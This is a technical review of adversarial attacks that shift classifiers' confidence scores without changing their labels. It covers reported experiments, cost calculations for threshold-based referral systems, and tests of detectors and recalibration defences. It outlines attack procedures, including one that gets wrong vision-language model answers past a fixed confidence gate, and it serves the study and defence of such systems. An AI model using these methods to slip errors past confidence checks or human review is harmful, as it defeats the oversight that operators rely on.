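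For a fairer comparison, Obadinma and colleagues selected test images that the model classified with confidence within one percentage point of 80% or 90%, and counted the queries needed to raise or lower that confidence by ten points. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, lowering confidence from 90% took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. Lowering confidence took fewer queries in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, three datasets and two starting confidence levels.

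They don't explain the asymmetry, but part of it may come from measuring the distance in percentage points. The following calculation is not in their paper. Small changes to the input move the logits roughly in proportion, and the log-odds of the predicted class change one for one with its logit. Near certainty, a large change in log-odds produces only a small change in probability:

$$0.90 \to 0.80: \;\; \log 9 - \log 4 = 0.81 \qquad\qquad 0.90 \to 0.99: \;\; \log 99 - \log 9 = 2.40$$

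The rise is counted to 0.99 because softmax never quite reaches 1, and the attack ended at an average of 0.990. By this measure, the rise is about three times as far as the drop. The attacks also overshot their targets somewhat, so this table uses the average confidence they actually reached:

| Starting confidence | Direction | Confidence reached | Change in log-odds | Average queries | Queries per unit of log-odds |
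|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Down | 0.779 | 0.94 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 0.90 | Up | 0.990 | 2.40 | 36.5 | 15 |
| 0.80 | Down | 0.679 | 0.64 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.80 | Up | 0.913 | 0.96 | 9.8 | 10 |

When confidence starts at 80%, log-odds explain the whole difference between raising and lowering it. When it starts at 90%, they explain much of the difference, but raising confidence is still harder per unit of log-odds.

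Log-odds explain much less of the difference between lowering and raising confidence for the ViT. From 80%, lowering confidence took 8.8 queries and raising it took 55.8, although the two changes were nearly equal in log-odds (0.72 and 0.81). This may be because Square Attack's random squares are more likely to hide part of an object than to make it easier to recognise.

The ViT's most extreme result, 20 queries to lower confidence from 90% and 884 to raise it, deserves less weight. The average and median for the rise are identical, as are their error margins, which would happen if only one or two attacks in each run reached the target. The result still suggests that raising the ViT's confidence from 90% to near certainty was very hard, but 884 is a poor estimate of the number of queries typically needed.

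### Budget and access

Obadinma and colleagues tried $L_\infty$ budgets from 0.005 to 0.25, and ECE rose sharply at small budgets and then levelled off. Larger budgets hardly improved the underconfidence attack on the ResNet-50, because small ones had already brought most predictions close to a tie.

They also varied the number of iterations for the maximum miscalibration attack. The ResNet-50 was heavily miscalibrated after 100 iterations, and ECE began to level off at about 500. The unmodified Square Attack, which tries to change the label, greatly reduced accuracy but produced a lower ECE at every number of iterations they tested.

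The $L_2$ version of the attack was weaker, but the two versions' budgets aren't equivalent. With an $L_2$ budget of 5, the underconfidence attack on the ResNet-50 gave an ECE of 0.399 on CIFAR-100 and 0.190 on traffic signs, compared with 0.540 and 0.396 for the $L_\infty$ version. The $L_\infty$ budget allows all 150,528 values of an image to change by 0.05, which gives an $L_2$ norm of about 19, almost four times the $L_2$ attacker's limit.

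The white-box underconfidence attack on the ResNet-50 reached an ECE of only 0.213 on CIFAR-100, even though white-box access would normally help an attacker. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the changes they made to preserve the label, and the attack also ran for only ten steps. On Caltech-101 it did slightly better than the black-box version (0.388 against 0.361), so these results don't show that gradients are useless for confidence attacks.

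The white-box maximum miscalibration attack gave an even lower ECE on CIFAR-100, 0.187, although it is supposed to be the worst case. Binning may explain this. If the attack leaves many right answers at high confidence and raises wrong answers into the same bin, the bin's accuracy falls towards its confidence and the measured error shrinks. The attack is the worst case for ECE only when it separates right and wrong answers into different bins.

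### Larger models

Larger models take more queries to attack but don't end up clearly better calibrated. These are the black-box results on CIFAR-100, including the Swin transformer, a later relative of the ViT:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, underconfidence | Average queries, underconfidence | ECE, overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.854 | 0.531 | 61 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.881 | 0.540 | 74 | 0.124 |
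| ResNet-152 | 0.883 | 0.538 | 90 | 0.077 |
| ViT-base | 0.935 | 0.572 | 119 | 0.043 |
| ViT-large | 0.936 | 0.536 | 154 | 0.039 |
| Swin-tiny | 0.883 | 0.500 | 109 | 0.074 |
| Swin-small | 0.899 | 0.507 | 140 | 0.065 |
| Swin-base | 0.939 | 0.464 | 192 | 0.039 |
| Swin-large | 0.943 | 0.455 | 178 | 0.039 |

Knowing the true labels helped the attacker less than theory suggests. The maximum miscalibration attack, which uses those labels, raised ECE more than the underconfidence attack did, by 0.066 on the ResNet-50 and 0.044 on the ViT-base, but by at most 0.006 on the other models tested with both attacks.

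On the ResNet-152, the average confidence was also almost the same after both attacks (0.472 and 0.473). Raising the confidence of the wrong answers from about 0.5 to nearly 1 should have increased the average by about 0.05, so the overconfidence half of the attack seems to have had little effect in that experiment.

Obadinma and colleagues also trained models on versions of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 10, 50 or 100 times as many images as the smallest. The more balanced the training data, the better the models resisted the maximum miscalibration attack.

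### Transfer to other models

An attacker who can't query the target may prepare images on a different model and hope they also work on the target. Obadinma and colleagues ran underconfidence attacks against a ViT and gave the images to a ResNet-50. Images from the black-box attack lowered the ResNet's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.780, a much smaller drop than the direct attack achieved. Images from the white-box attack lowered it to 0.729, a slightly larger drop than the direct white-box attack achieved.

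Obadinma and colleagues also tested an ensemble that averages the outputs of the ViT and the ResNet. The black-box images lowered its average confidence from 0.920 to 0.708, and the white-box images lowered it to 0.637. They conclude that an ensemble doesn't fully protect against calibration attacks.

However, the transferred attack seems to have changed many of the ensemble's labels. ECE is always at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Before the attack, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.028, so its accuracy was at least 0.892. After the white-box attack, its ECE was 0.048, so its accuracy was at most 0.685. On the black-box images, its accuracy was at most 0.799.

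This makes sense because the attacker checked only that the ViT kept its label. The low ECE of 0.048 means that the ensemble's confidence fell along with its accuracy and still matched it on average. Anyone monitoring the error rate would notice the attack.

### Are more accurate models more vulnerable?

Dang and colleagues claim that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the same ECE for a perfect underconfidence attack as above, q − 1/K, but a very different one for a perfect overconfidence attack:

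$$\text{ECE}_{\text{over}} = \frac{(K-2)\,q + 1}{K}$$

With ten classes and an accuracy of 0.9, the formula gives 0.82, while 1 − q is 0.1. The formula can't be right for ordinary ECE, because it assigns an ECE of 0.9 to a classifier that is always right and always gives a confidence of 1, which is perfectly calibrated.

The proof, in the paper's Appendix D.1, uses a different measure called class-wise ECE. For each class k, this measure sorts all inputs into bins by the probability the classifier assigns to k. It then compares the average probability in each bin with the fraction of the bin's inputs that truly belong to k, and averages the errors over the classes. But the proof doesn't establish the result for this measure either, because it contains a counting mistake.

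After a perfect overconfidence attack, every picture that the model doesn't classify as a cat, for example, has a cat probability of 0, so these pictures share a bin. The error in that bin is the fraction of them that are cats. The proof instead counts the pictures of other classes that the model classified correctly, so a correctly classified dog increases the error for "cat".

Let $b_{ij}$ be the number of inputs that the model assigns to class i and that truly belong to class j, and N the total number of inputs. The proof uses $b_{ii}$ where its own definition requires $b_{ik}$. With the correct count, the class-wise ECE is

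$$\frac{1}{KN} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \sum_{i \neq k} b_{ik} + \sum_{j \neq k} b_{kj} \right) = \frac{2(1-q)}{K}$$

Each wrong prediction counts twice, once for the true class and once for the class the model wrongly chose. With ten classes and an accuracy of 0.9, the result is 0.02. Like 1 − q, this value falls as accuracy rises and is zero for a perfect classifier.

The underconfidence formula, by contrast, is right for ordinary ECE but not for the class-wise measure in the proof. If each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K on every input, the class-wise error for class k is the difference between 1/K and the share of inputs that belong to k. When the classes are equally common, this error is zero, whatever the accuracy.

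Dang and colleagues also derive a corollary that both attacks do more damage when there are more classes. But for overconfidence attacks and ordinary ECE, the number of classes, K, makes no difference, because 1 − q doesn't contain K.

Their measured ECE is also far below the theorem's prediction, which is above 0.5 for any model with three or more classes and an accuracy above one half. They ran the overconfidence attack on four citation networks, each with five calibration methods, and ECE was between 0.018 and 0.088. Weak attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, since a simpler version brought confidence close to 1 in their preliminary test.

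ECE fell in six of those 20 cases, as it had for several of the image classifiers. The largest drop was from 0.130 to 0.088, on PubMed with a calibration method called CaGCN.

The results for the Swin transformers are also evidence against the theorem. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 0.883 to 0.943 and ECE under the overconfidence attack fell from 0.074 to 0.039, as expected from 1 − q. ECE under the underconfidence attack also fell, from 0.500 to 0.455, even though q − 1/K rises with accuracy. The underconfidence attacks stopped so far from the ideal that their ECE depended more on how low the search could push each model's confidence than on the model's accuracy.

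## What happens to decisions that rely on the confidence?

Systems that use a classifier's confidence usually compare it with a threshold. They accept predictions above the threshold and, for the rest, refer the case to a person or decline to answer. Researchers call this selective classification. An attack on the confidence does damage by moving cases across the threshold, and how much depends on the consequences of errors and referrals.

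### When to accept a prediction

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace the standard rule to work by Chow in 1970. Let an error cost $c_E$ and a referral $c_R$. If a prediction has probability p of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p)\,c_E$ on average and referring it costs $c_R$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_E < c_R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{c_R}{c_E}$$

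With an error cost of 10 and a referral cost of 2, the threshold is 0.8. The p in this rule is the actual probability that the prediction is right. A real system has to use the confidence in place of p, so the rule reliably gives the lowest cost only if the confidence is calibrated.

Operators who can't quantify the loss from an error can instead use coverage, the share of predictions the system accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those it accepts. They may set a maximum selective risk and accept as many predictions as that allows, or set a minimum coverage and keep the selective risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the expected loss from accepting a prediction.

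*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a labelled sample to choose which predictions to accept, so that the selective risk (the error rate among accepted predictions) stays below a target. This works if new cases resemble the sample, but an attacker chooses inputs that don't.

### The cost of each attack

These numbers are invented for illustration. A classifier with ten classes handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. Each error adds 10 to the total loss and each referral adds 2, so the confidence threshold for accepting a prediction is 0.8. Before any attack, the system accepts 800 cases, 24 of them wrong, and refers the other 200, which contain the remaining 76 errors. The total loss is 24 × 10 + 200 × 2 = 640.

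The table shows what happens if each attack fully succeeds. The last column is for a different system, which always refers the 200 least confident cases and breaks ties at random.

| Attack | Accepted | Errors among them | Referred | Cost with a fixed threshold | Cost with 200 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 24 | 200 | 640 | 640 |
| Overconfidence | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
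| Underconfidence | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Random confidence | about 222 | about 22 | about 778 | about 1,780 | about 1,200 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 100 | 100 | 900 | 2,800 | 1,400 |

Full overconfidence has the same effect as removing the threshold, and full underconfidence has the same effect as removing the classifier. With accuracy q, they cost $(1-q)\,c_E$ and $c_R$ per case. Overconfidence therefore costs more exactly when

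$$(1-q)\,c_E > c_R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < 1 - \frac{c_R}{c_E}$$

which is when the accuracy is below the threshold. Here it is above (0.9 against 0.8), so underconfidence costs more. If an error cost 50 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.96. Full overconfidence would then cost 5,000 and full underconfidence still only 2,000.

A real attacker may be able to alter only a few cases, so the harm per case also matters. Moving a right answer from accepted to referred raises the cost by 2, and moving a wrong one lowers it by 8. In the accepted group, where 97% of answers are right, an underconfidence attack adds an average of 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 8 = 1.70 per case. In the referred group, where 62% are right, an overconfidence attack adds an average of 0.38 × 8 − 0.62 × 2 = 1.80 per case. The two attacks are almost equally harmful per case, and full underconfidence adds more to the total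 cost only because it moves four times as many cases.

The system with 200 fixed referrals is less exposed to the worst attacks, because an attacker can't overload its reviewers with extra referrals. It depends only on the ranking, so an attack that raised every confidence but kept the order would have no effect. Under full overconfidence, it does worse than the fixed threshold because it still uses reviewers' time on 200 referrals, which it now chooses at random.

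These figures hold only if reviewers are always right and have time for every case. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, the effective cost of a referral is 2.5 and the best threshold drops to 0.75. If they have time for only 300 cases and the system accepts the rest automatically, a full underconfidence attack lets through about 70 errors, compared with 24 before the attack, so it adds errors as well as wasting the reviewers' time.

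### Reversing the ranking without changing a label

Galil and El-Yaniv ran an attack close to maximum miscalibration on ImageNet classifiers. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the image and keep only its sign.
2. Shift every pixel value by ε, in the direction that lowers the confidence if the prediction is right and in the direction that raises it if the prediction is wrong.
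3. If the predicted class has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If nothing works, leave the image as it was.

The white-box attacker uses the victim model's gradient, while the black-box attacker uses the gradient from ten ResNet-50 networks and needs only the victim's predicted class. Obadinma and colleagues' black-box attack needs more information, because it relies on the victim's predicted probabilities.

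Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The area under it is the average selective risk over all thresholds, so a lower AURC is better.

Two reference values, which are not in the paper, make the results easier to read. Let e be the model's error rate. If confidence has nothing to do with correctness, the selective risk is about e at every coverage, so AURC is about e. If every wrong answer ranks above every right one, the selective risk is 1 up to coverage e and then falls as e divided by the coverage c. The area is

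$$e + \int_{e}^{1} \frac{e}{c}\, dc = e\,(1 - \ln e)$$

The attacks left accuracy on the 50,000 test images unchanged. Pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Error rate | AURC before | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Fully reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
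| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.223 | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.282 | 0.090 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.229 | 0.067 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.566 |
| VGG16 | 0.265 | 0.081 | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.362 | 0.572 | 0.617 |

The stronger white-box attack almost completely reversed the confidence ranking on every model. If a user kept only the most confident 20% of the attacked EfficientNet's predictions, almost all of them would be wrong.

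The black-box attack with ε = 0.005 was much weaker. On four of the five models, AURC stayed below the error rate, so ranking predictions by confidence was still better than ranking them at random. ResNet-50 was the exception, probably because the attacker's substitute networks were also ResNet-50s. With ε = 0.05, the ranking was worse than random on all five models.

The results at a budget of 0.0005 apply only to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the image would round away a change that small.

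A larger budget doesn't always do more harm. For VGG16, the black-box attack with ε = 0.005 caused more errors at coverages above 0.6 than the one with ε = 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that one large step may overshoot and that several smaller ones would avoid this.

### Other measures of confidence

The same attack works on deep ensembles, though not quite as well. In the appendix, Galil and El-Yaniv report white-box results for a single ResNet-50 and for ensembles of three, five and ten. With ε = 0.0005, AURC was 0.269, 0.177, 0.155 and 0.134, so each increase in size helped. With ε = 0.005, AURC was above 0.5 for all four.

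Ledda and colleagues later found ensembles to be the least robust method they tested. They measured how far a 150-step overconfidence attack could reduce an ensemble's uncertainty, while Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well the ranking held up under a single-step attack in either direction, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested two attacks on networks with Monte Carlo dropout. The direct attack targeted the entropy the system used, and the indirect attack targeted the softmax confidence of the same network with dropout switched off. At ε = 0.005, the indirect attack did more damage, raising AURC for MobileNetV2 with 30 passes to 0.623, compared with 0.588 for the direct attack. An attacker therefore doesn't need a new attack when a system replaces the confidence score with entropy.

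SelectiveNet is a network with a separate output, trained to decide which predictions to accept. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two versions on CIFAR-10 and measured selective risk at the coverage each version had before the attack. Again, the attack on softmax did slightly more harm than an attack on the selection output itself:

| Network inside SelectiveNet | Coverage | Error rate on all images | Selective risk before | Selective risk after |
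|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.8% | 5.17% | 0.12% | 7.96% |
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 6.46% | 0.67% | 8.29% |

After the attack, the accepted predictions were less accurate than the predictions as a whole. With the ResNet-18 version, the attacker got nearly every error accepted. If all the errors had been accepted, the selective risk would have been 5.17 / 0.648 = 7.98%, only slightly above the measured value.

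### When the threshold does more harm than good

AURC and the SelectiveNet test compare models at a given coverage, but a deployed system usually keeps its confidence threshold fixed. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed threshold in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. A vision-language model answers questions about images in free text and has no fixed list of classes, but a system can still accept or refer its answers by confidence, as it can with a classifier.

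The researchers attacked four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions, which gives 12 combinations. Each combination had 1,000 questions, half of which the model answered correctly. The attacker had white-box access, could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and had to leave every character of the answer unchanged. The researchers saved each attacked image with the usual 256 brightness levels, so rounding can't undo these attacks.

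The simulated system combines several confidence estimates. Its threshold was set so that it accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images, and was then kept fixed. The attacker altered images to target a simpler measure, the probability of the answer's words, and these images were then passed to the full system. In the worst case, the system accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. On one combination, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 0.744 to 0.182.

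Half the answers in these tests were wrong, which is more than in normal use, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues also reweighted the results to each model's natural error rate. After reweighting, the accepted answers were less accurate than the model's answers overall in 8 of the 12 combinations, and in all 12 when the attacker targeted the full system directly. Across the experiments, average AURC rose from 0.30 to 0.80. When half the answers are wrong, AURC is 0.85 if every wrong answer gets higher confidence than every correct one.

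Those attacks used the true labels. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attack that doesn't. It lowers the confidence of answers the model was sure of and raises it for the rest. Unlike the other attacks that don't need the true labels, this one can reverse the ranking, because the model's original confidence is a clue to which answers are right. They tested two confidence measures this way, and AUROC was between 0.26 and 0.46 in all 12 combinations.

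In the invented example, such an attacker would get the 200 doubtful cases accepted and the 800 others referred. The total cost would be 76 × 10 + 800 × 2 = 2,360, close to the 2,800 that an attacker who knows every true label would cause. The better the confidence was before the attack, the more damage this attacker can do.

To get these results, an attacker needs access to the model's gradients and control over the image. The perturbations don't transfer from one model to another, so the threat is greatest for models whose weights are public.

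### Prediction sets

A system that uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes, might refer any case whose set has more than one class. The guarantee that the set contains the true class with, say, 90% probability normally depends on new inputs resembling those used to set up the method, and an attacker can break this condition. According to Khanmohammadi and colleagues, Gendler and colleagues (2022) and Yan and colleagues (2024) developed versions whose guarantee holds under perturbation. But the guarantee covers only whether the set contains the true class. A set of all the classes always does, so the guarantee alone doesn't stop an attacker from enlarging the sets until the system refers every case.

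### What does low confidence trigger?

The papers on these attacks illustrate harm with scenarios of what an attacker could do, such as Ledda and colleagues' tumour outlines, Obadinma and colleagues' stop sign and Dang and colleagues' fraudster. None of these examples is a report of an attack on a system in use.

Suppose that in tumour review, the harm of missing a tumour is scored as 100, a false alarm as 5 and a referral to a doctor as 2. The system should accept "no tumour" only if the probability of a tumour is below 2/100, which means a confidence above 0.98. It should accept "tumour" only if the probability of no tumour is below 2/5, which means a confidence above 0.6. An attacker who raises the confidence in "no tumour" from 0.97 to 0.99 would stop that scan from being referred to a doctor, but would hardly change ECE.

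Some medical software already uses a classifier's confidence to make decisions. Obadinma and colleagues cite an algorithm by Dyer and colleagues (2021) that helps radiologists by marking chest X-rays as normal when its confidence is high. They also cite Penso and colleagues (2024), who warn that confident but wrong predictions can have disastrous consequences if experts don't review them.

Obadinma and colleagues describe a car that misreads a stop sign and doesn't brake because an overconfidence attack has raised its confidence in the misreading. Their experiments used photographs of signs, not a moving car. Their underconfidence attack left the ResNet-50's average confidence on signs so low that more than a quarter of the signs must have ended up below 0.8. A car that turns to its other sensors when confidence is low may be little affected, but one that ignores signs it is unsure of could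 drive past a stop sign it had read correctly.

Fraud screening has the same problem. In Dang and colleagues' scenario, an underconfidence attack lowers an account's fraud score from 99% to 60%. A bank that reviews every account above 50% will still catch it, but a bank that blocks accounts above 95% and has time to review only the few hundred with the next-highest scores may never look at it. The fraudster would then escape even though the model still classifies the account as fraudulent.

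Some systems simply do nothing when confidence is low. Obadinma and colleagues mention security software that uses confidence to decide whether to send an alert about suspicious activity, and a legal tool that passes on only high-confidence findings for further processing. In such systems the usual mapping, with overconfidence threatening integrity and underconfidence threatening availability, no longer works:

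| What the system does when confidence is low | Effect of lowering confidence | Effect of raising confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a person to check | Reviewers waste time on good outputs | Errors escape review |
| Sends no alert | Real threats go unnoticed | People chase false alarms |
| Uses a fallback, such as another sensor | The system depends on the fallback | The fallback doesn't get to correct errors |

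Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attack-inspired Calibration Loss for Calibrating Crack Recognition*, describe the risks of overconfidence and underconfidence in inspecting bridges and other structures. They studied ordinary miscalibration, not attacks that distort confidence in deployed systems, and found that the networks were overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. They warn that underconfidence can leave cracks unrecognised, while overconfidence can lead the networks to label sound surfaces as cracked, which adds to the manual checking. They also warn that a confident "no crack" on a cracked surface may escape review, so the harm doesn't depend only on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident.

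### Sending cases to the wrong reviewer

In learning to defer, a trained component called the rejector sends each case either to the model or to one of several experts to minimize expected cost. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) defines two attacks that perturb the input to change where the rejector sends the case. One sends it anywhere but the best choice, and the other sends it to a particular expert.

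In the second attack, an attacker who works with a specialist paid per case can send that specialist more cases and share the fees. The answers might all be right, so an operator who monitors accuracy might not notice. Protecting the classifier's own confidence wouldn't necessarily prevent either attack, because the rejector is a separate target.

### How people respond to misleading confidence

A person who reads the confidence and decides what to do may not apply a fixed threshold. Obadinma and colleagues summarise several experiments on how people respond to confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied how it affects trust when people also see other indicators of the model's performance. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people rely more on an AI system's prediction when it comes with high confidence, so an overconfidence attack on a wrong answer would probably make people more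 likely to follow it.

Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) tracked people's trust over time and found that it fell after both confident wrong answers and unconfident right ones. Confident wrong answers did more damage, and a few of these were enough to reduce both trust and the performance of people working with the system. Trust was very hard to rebuild afterwards. Obadinma and colleagues point out that a maximum miscalibration attack produces both kinds of answer.

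The experiments concern misleading confidence in general, so applying them to attacks is an inference. If the results do carry over, the cost calculation above leaves out a lasting effect, because someone who has stopped trusting the system may keep checking or ignoring its good answers long after the attack ends.

Attackers can also manipulate trust through the explanation that comes with an answer. *When AI Persuades* (2026) studies attackers who give people plausible explanations for wrong answers, without altering the model or its predictions. Protecting the confidence score would not stop such an attacker, who can make a wrong answer convincing whatever the score.

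## Can the attacks be detected or corrected after training?

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can still screen its inputs for tampering or adjust the confidence it reports. Neither remedy is reliable so far. Detectors that catch nearly all ordinary adversarial images miss many images from confidence attacks. The adjustments that give the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) after an attack can still leave wrong answers with higher confidence than right ones.

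### Detectors

Obadinma and colleagues tried three standard detectors on images they had altered to attack a ResNet-50. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses an image's nearest neighbours in the network's internal layers to estimate how many directions the data spread in around it. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the image's internal features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how those features normally vary. The spectral detector uses a Fourier transform to break the image down into coarse and fine patterns and checks for an unusual mix. Each detector passes its measurements to a simple classifier, which labels the image as attacked or clean.

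Here are the results on CIFAR-100. The AUC is the AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones, as a percentage:

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, ordinary | 90.1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Black-box, underconfidence | 54.2 | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| Black-box, overconfidence | 63.9 | 78.1 | 52.3 |
| White-box, ordinary | 93.7 | 99.3 | 100 |
| White-box, underconfidence | 64.5 | 83.1 | 74.9 |
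| White-box, overconfidence | 88.7 | 96.7 | 94.2 |

Neither attack type was consistently harder to detect. Underconfidence attacks were harder to detect in all nine white-box comparisons (three detectors on three datasets). In the black-box comparisons, overconfidence attacks were harder for the Mahalanobis and spectral detectors to detect, while underconfidence attacks were harder for LID.

A likely explanation is that detectability depends more on how much of the image changes than on the direction of the attack. The median black-box overconfidence attack on this network ended after one query, so at least half of those images had at most one altered square. The white-box underconfidence attack changed far fewer pixels at each step than the overconfidence attack because it had a higher dropout rate. LID's black-box results don't fit this explanation. A fair test of the effect of direction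 would compare attacks that change the same amount of the image.

Even the detectors with better scores would raise many false alarms in use. The Mahalanobis detector classified 80.5% of images correctly against black-box underconfidence attacks. If it errs equally often on clean and attacked images, and one image in 100 has been attacked, then out of 1,000 images it would catch about 8 of the 10 attacked ones and also flag about 193 clean ones. If a person has to review the flagged images, these false alarms create the extra work that an underconfidence attacker wants.

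Heat maps of the regions that most influence a prediction don't help much in detecting attacks. Obadinma and colleagues compared these maps before and after attacks that moved confidence by at least ten points, and saw little or no difference.

A service can also monitor the sequence of queries to detect attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) notes that this limits how many queries an attacker can make. The black-box underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100 sent a median of 43 nearly identical images, which a monitor might notice. But an attacker with the network's weights can search offline and submit only the final image.

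### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, T, fitted on clean examples. A T above 1 lowers every confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The predicted class stays the same because dividing by T doesn't change which logit is largest.

Temperature scaling can't undo changes that differ from input to input, because it uses the same temperature, T, for every input. With two classes, it divides the log-odds by T. Suppose an attacker lowers the confidence in a right answer from 0.95 to 0.55 and raises the confidence in a wrong one from 0.60 to 0.95. Restoring the original confidences would take a T of 0.07 for the right answer and 7.3 for the wrong one. The clean examples used to choose T don't show either change.

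Splines are more flexible. They fit a smooth curve that converts each confidence into a better calibrated one, but the curve also comes from clean data. Obadinma and colleagues tested both methods, and several others, against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Correction | ECE before the attack | ECE after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 |
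| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.617 |
| Splines | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| AAA | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling and splines improved calibration on clean images but made it slightly worse after the attack. This makes sense because the network was overconfident on clean images, so both methods learned to lower its confidence. The attack had already lowered confidence in the right answers, and the correction lowered it further.

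Splines did much better on some other models. On Caltech-101, they kept the ResNet-50's ECE to 0.104, compared with 0.397 without a defense. The ResNet-50 is right about 97% of the time, so a curve fitted to its predictions on clean inputs may give high confidence almost everywhere and raise the confidences that the attacker has lowered.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) found a similar problem without an attacker. Some methods explain a prediction by altering parts of the input and observing how the output changes. On inputs altered this way, a temperature fitted on unaltered inputs increased a vision transformer's maximum calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306. An adaptive correction consistently improved calibration, but the person using an explanation method makes the alterations and knows what they are.

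A correction that depends on the type of attack requires a reliable way to detect which attack, if any, an image has undergone. Obadinma and colleagues tested a version of multi-domain temperature scaling that finds separate temperatures for clean, underconfidence-attacked and overconfidence-attacked images, then predicts a temperature for each new image from its features. It barely helped, partly because it couldn't reliably distinguish the attacks.

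### Why an increasing correction can't repair the ranking

Suppose that after an attack a wrong answer has confidence w and a right answer has a lower confidence r. Let g be any correction that turns higher confidences into higher ones. Then

$$w > r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(w) > g(r)$$

so the wrong answer still ranks above the right one. This holds for every pair, so AUROC stays exactly as the attacker left it.

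If g is flat in places, it gives some pairs of predictions the same confidence, and AUROC counts each tie as half. This can raise the AUROC of a fully reversed ranking from 0 to at most 0.5, which it reaches when g gives every prediction the same confidence. If that confidence equals the model's accuracy, ECE is zero. A decreasing function would correct the ranking of attacked predictions but reverse the ranking of clean ones.

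With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence. For example, the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) both start with a confidence of 0.50, but T = 0.5 raises the first to 0.51 and the second to 0.67. An operator who fits T to clean data has no reason to expect these changes to rank wrong answers lower. With two classes, the ranking stays the same.

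If the operator corrects the confidence scores with an increasing function g and moves the acceptance threshold from t to g(t), the system accepts the same predictions as before.

### Compression scaling

Obadinma and colleagues propose compression scaling, which raises low confidences into a narrow range near the top. They reason that an accurate classifier is usually confident, so attacks do most of their harm by lowering confidence. The method splits the confidence scale into bins and maps each one to a narrower bin higher up. It then searches for a temperature that gives each image its new confidence without changing the predicted class.

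The target range is usually the top three or four of 15 equal bins. If three equal bins covering the whole scale map in order to the top three, the rule is simply

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.8 + 0.2\,p$$

The rule raises a confidence of 0.45 to 0.89 and one of 0.97 to 0.994. On the attacked ResNet-50, where confidence averaged about 0.44 for right answers and at least 0.97 for wrong ones, it would give an ECE of about 0.22, close to the measured 0.218. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the same rule would raise the clean ECE to at least 0.10, twice the published figure. But the calculation shows how ECE can fall by almost two thirds while the wrong answers keep the highest confidences.

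Compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Obadinma and colleagues argue that it can also preserve much of the ranking, because wrong answers start with low confidence and are hard to push very high. But on this ResNet-50, the attack did push them very high. The published measures for the defence are ECE and a related calibration error, which don't show whether the ranking was preserved.

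The classifier must also be accurate. A classifier with 60% accuracy whose confidence is always above 0.8 would have an ECE of at least 0.2 before any attack.

The effect on decisions depends on the threshold. In the invented example with 1,000 cases, an error cost of 10 and a referral cost of 2, the rule above would lift every prediction over the 0.8 threshold:

| System | Cost without an attack | Cost under full maximum miscalibration |
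|---|---|---|
| No compression, threshold 0.8 | 640 | 2,800 |
| Compression, threshold 0.8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compression, threshold moved to 0.96 | 640 | 2,800 |

If the operator keeps the old threshold, compression limits the damage because the system accepts every prediction, which has the same effect as switching off referrals. Compression makes no difference once the threshold is adjusted.

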